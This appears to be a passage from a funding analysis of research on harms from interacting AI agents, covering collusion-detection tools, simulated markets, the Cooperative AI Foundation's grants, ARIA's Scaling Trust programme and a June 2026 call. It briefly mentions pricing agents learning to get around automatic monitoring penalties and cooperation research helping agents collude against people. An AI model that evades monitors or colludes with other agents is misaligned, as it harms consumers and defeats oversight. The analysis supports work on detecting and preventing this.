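To compare this effect with the usual concern about duplication, let g be the amount by which a grant raises the chance of a working tool. Let u be the chance that somebody uses the tool, and r the chance that it would have appeared soon without the grant. The value of the grant is then proportional to:

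g × u × (1 − r)

Suppose a grant raises the chance of a working tool by 10 percentage points if nobody else would build it. In a field with no regulator, nobody else would, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone uses the tool, so the grant adds 1 percentage point to the chance that a working tool is in use. In a field with a strong regulator, the chance of use is 60%, but there is a 50% chance that the regulator or an academic would have produced the tool anyway, so the grant adds 3 points. With the other figures unchanged, the grant does more in the regulated field unless the chance that someone else would have produced the tool is above about 83%.

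Coverage can therefore lower the value of research if the people already in the field would build the tool themselves, or raise it if they are waiting for someone to give them the tool.

### Detection tools and simulated markets

The case that existing coverage makes another grant more valuable is fairly strong for tools that detect collusion. The UK competition authority could use a better test immediately, because it may be able to tackle tacit collusion through its market investigations. An American prosecutor would have less use for the test, because they have to prove an agreement.

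On Critch's argument, a tool might be developed before the rule that requires it. A legislator who wanted online marketplaces to monitor pricing agents would first have to show that monitoring works. The automatic penalties in *Institutional AI* are early evidence that monitoring can work, though agents might learn to get around them. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if doing so would make a rule easier to pass.

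California's law on pricing algorithms is a partial counterexample to Critch's argument, because legislators passed it without waiting for a reliable way to detect collusion. But that law only forbids certain conduct, and the argument fits better where a rule would require companies to do something new, such as monitoring their customers' agents.

The case for outside funding is weaker for simulated markets. The Bank of England could use the results, but its own simulation, Project Logos, may well cover the most obvious experiments. The June 2026 funding call also invites proposals for virtual marketplaces. These could have other uses, such as testing agents that buy and sell goods, but the funders would need to check that they aren't paying for much the same simulator twice.

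Threat resistance has the opposite problem. Few people outside the alignment field are likely to do the research, and no authority is ready to use the results. The main users would be AI developers, who may prefer simpler defences. Because no authority is responsible for the problem, the research is more neglected, but its results are also less likely to be applied.

Critch expected weak demand for solutions to harms with several causes, because harm is easier to define and punish legally when one party is responsible. He therefore expected research on preventing AI's harmful side effects to stay somewhat neglected, scoring its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2020 and a projected 4 for 2030.

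More research on interacting AI systems could also increase the risks. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, 2 out of 10 for how much it helps human survival. He thought companies would mostly use it to deploy large numbers of fast, interacting machines. He thought the most promising part was research that helps agents cooperate, but that research could also help them collude against people.

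### How much money goes to interaction harms

Targeted funding is easier to trace than adjacent funding. A Cooperative AI Foundation page last updated in December 2024 lists 12 grants worth about $3.1 million in total, for projects running at various times between 2021 and 2026. Up to its 2025 call, the foundation's grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. The foundation is still young and, according to its blog, appointed its first chief executive only in September 2026.

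Even some of this money goes to other subjects. A $500,000 project at Stanford studies how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another, and a $233,264 project at Harvard looks for ways to make an AI system serve a whole group of people. Together they account for almost a quarter of the total. About 8% goes to two grants mainly about commitments and signals of intent, one to other researchers at Harvard and one to Halpern at Cornell.

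Alignment-funded work can also help the older fields. The foundation gave the University of Bonn €172,000 to study when agents learn to cooperate without their designer intending it. The researchers study this in games about shared resources, but competition authorities need to answer much the same question about agents that set prices.

The British government has committed much more. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. One team is developing software that designs rules for interactions between agents. Another is working on "self-proving" models, which accompany each answer with a proof that others can check. The programme awards new grants every quarter, and the resulting tools will compete in a public contest where they come under attack.

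An estimate of how neglected commitment devices are would miss this programme if it counted only the foundation's two grants, worth about $264,000. Even if only a fifth of the programme proved relevant to commitments, it would add about £10 million of work on them. The programme seems less relevant to other interaction harms, since none of the seven practical projects ARIA lists has collusion or extortion in its title.

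Funding for AI safety as a whole is larger still. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the research nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a single $36 million grant, more than three times the maximum for the whole June call. Schmidt Sciences has a separate 2026 programme on risks from the most advanced AI systems. According to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, one of its projects can receive $5 million or more, half of what all the projects in the June call will share.

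Much more money may follow, though Stan writes that the next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. If even a little of it reached interaction harms, A would grow quickly. Raising A from $10 million to $100 million would make the next dollar worth a tenth as much if there were no adjacent work. Adjacent work would also matter less, reducing the value of the next dollar by 29% instead of 80% at a relevance of 0.2.

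Nobody knows how much competition and market authorities spend on interacting AI systems. Their total budgets would be a poor estimate, because they cover everything from merger reviews to insider trading prosecutions. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war, but the share that concerns AI advisers responding to one another is also unknown. If it were 1% of $300 million, it would be $3 million a year, about as much as all 12 of the foundation's listed grants combined.

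A funder could narrow this uncertainty cheaply by asking the main authorities how many of their staff work on algorithmic pricing or AI trading, and what they would do with more staff. The answers would also show which tools the authorities want but don't expect to build, which would help to estimate u and r.

### What the June 2026 call pays for

The call offers up to $10 million. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for 33 grants of $300,000 or 10 grants of $1 million. Applications closed on 9 August, and the funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

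The Cooperative AI Foundation describes four research areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic environments for experiments, including virtual marketplaces and workflows that involve several organisations.
- The science of agent networks: how groups of agents gain new abilities, become volatile or fail.
- Agent infrastructure: tests of the systems for identity, reputation and commitment that agents from different owners will rely on.
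- Oversight and control: ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

Schmidt Sciences expects work in the later areas to build on work in the earlier ones, so a good testbed could make several other grants more useful. The complement argument therefore applies to grants within the call as well as to researchers and regulators.

The funders want to fill the gaps that market forces leave. The call concerns agents that serve different people or organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation rules out solutions that work only when one party controls all the agents. Companies have the strongest reason to develop those solutions themselves.

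The call excludes research on inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents, so it wouldn't fund work on the price differences in Project Deal. It also excludes policy research without a technical part. Researchers could use the money to build a collusion monitor, but not for a purely legal study of which authority should have the power to require one. If research and regulation are complements, another funder has to pay for the legal work.

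The foundation admits that it is often hard to judge whether work would happen soon without its support. If a grant produces a method two years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived, and the method stays useful for ten years, the grant adds two years of benefit rather than ten. But those two years could be especially valuable if companies settle on their protocols for agents during that time.

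The Cooperative AI Foundation is also less likely to fund research that depends heavily on features of today's systems that may soon change. It could sensibly leave studies of the pricing agents now on sale to competition authorities, which have to know how those agents behave even if the findings are out of date in a year. The foundation could then fund methods that will still work on later models.

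### Will multi-agent research still be neglected in 2030?

Critch also tried to predict how neglected each research area would become. He scored the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 4 for 2020, and expected it to reach 0 by 2030. The scores are subjective judgments of whether a field has made enough technical progress, not of how much attention it gets. Critch expected rapid growth because interacting agents provide useful training for one another. But he doubted that researchers would pay more attention to society's interests unless they changed their thinking.

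His prediction looks about half right four years before its deadline. Developers have made real progress with teams of agents that serve one customer, as Anthropic's experiments with shared software projects show. But when Google DeepMind announced its part in the June call, it wrote that the past decade's work had focused on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. The call's funders evidently don't expect the safety problems of agents with different owners to be solved by 2030 without dedicated work. A single score for all multi-agent research hides the difference between these agents and those that serve one customer.

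By contrast, Critch expected agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents make decisions, to be only slightly less neglected in 2030 (a score of 7) than in 2020 (8). This field includes much of the work on programs that read each other's code. Most of his examples of valuable work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety nonprofit) and from Conitzer's and Halpern's teams. Conitzer and Halpern later received about a fifth of the money in the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants. So the foundation has mostly strengthened existing groups in this area, and the theory of commitment still depends on a small number of people. ARIA's programme has begun to fund related theory, but so far it has funded only two teams, both with backgrounds in cryptography and the theory of computation.
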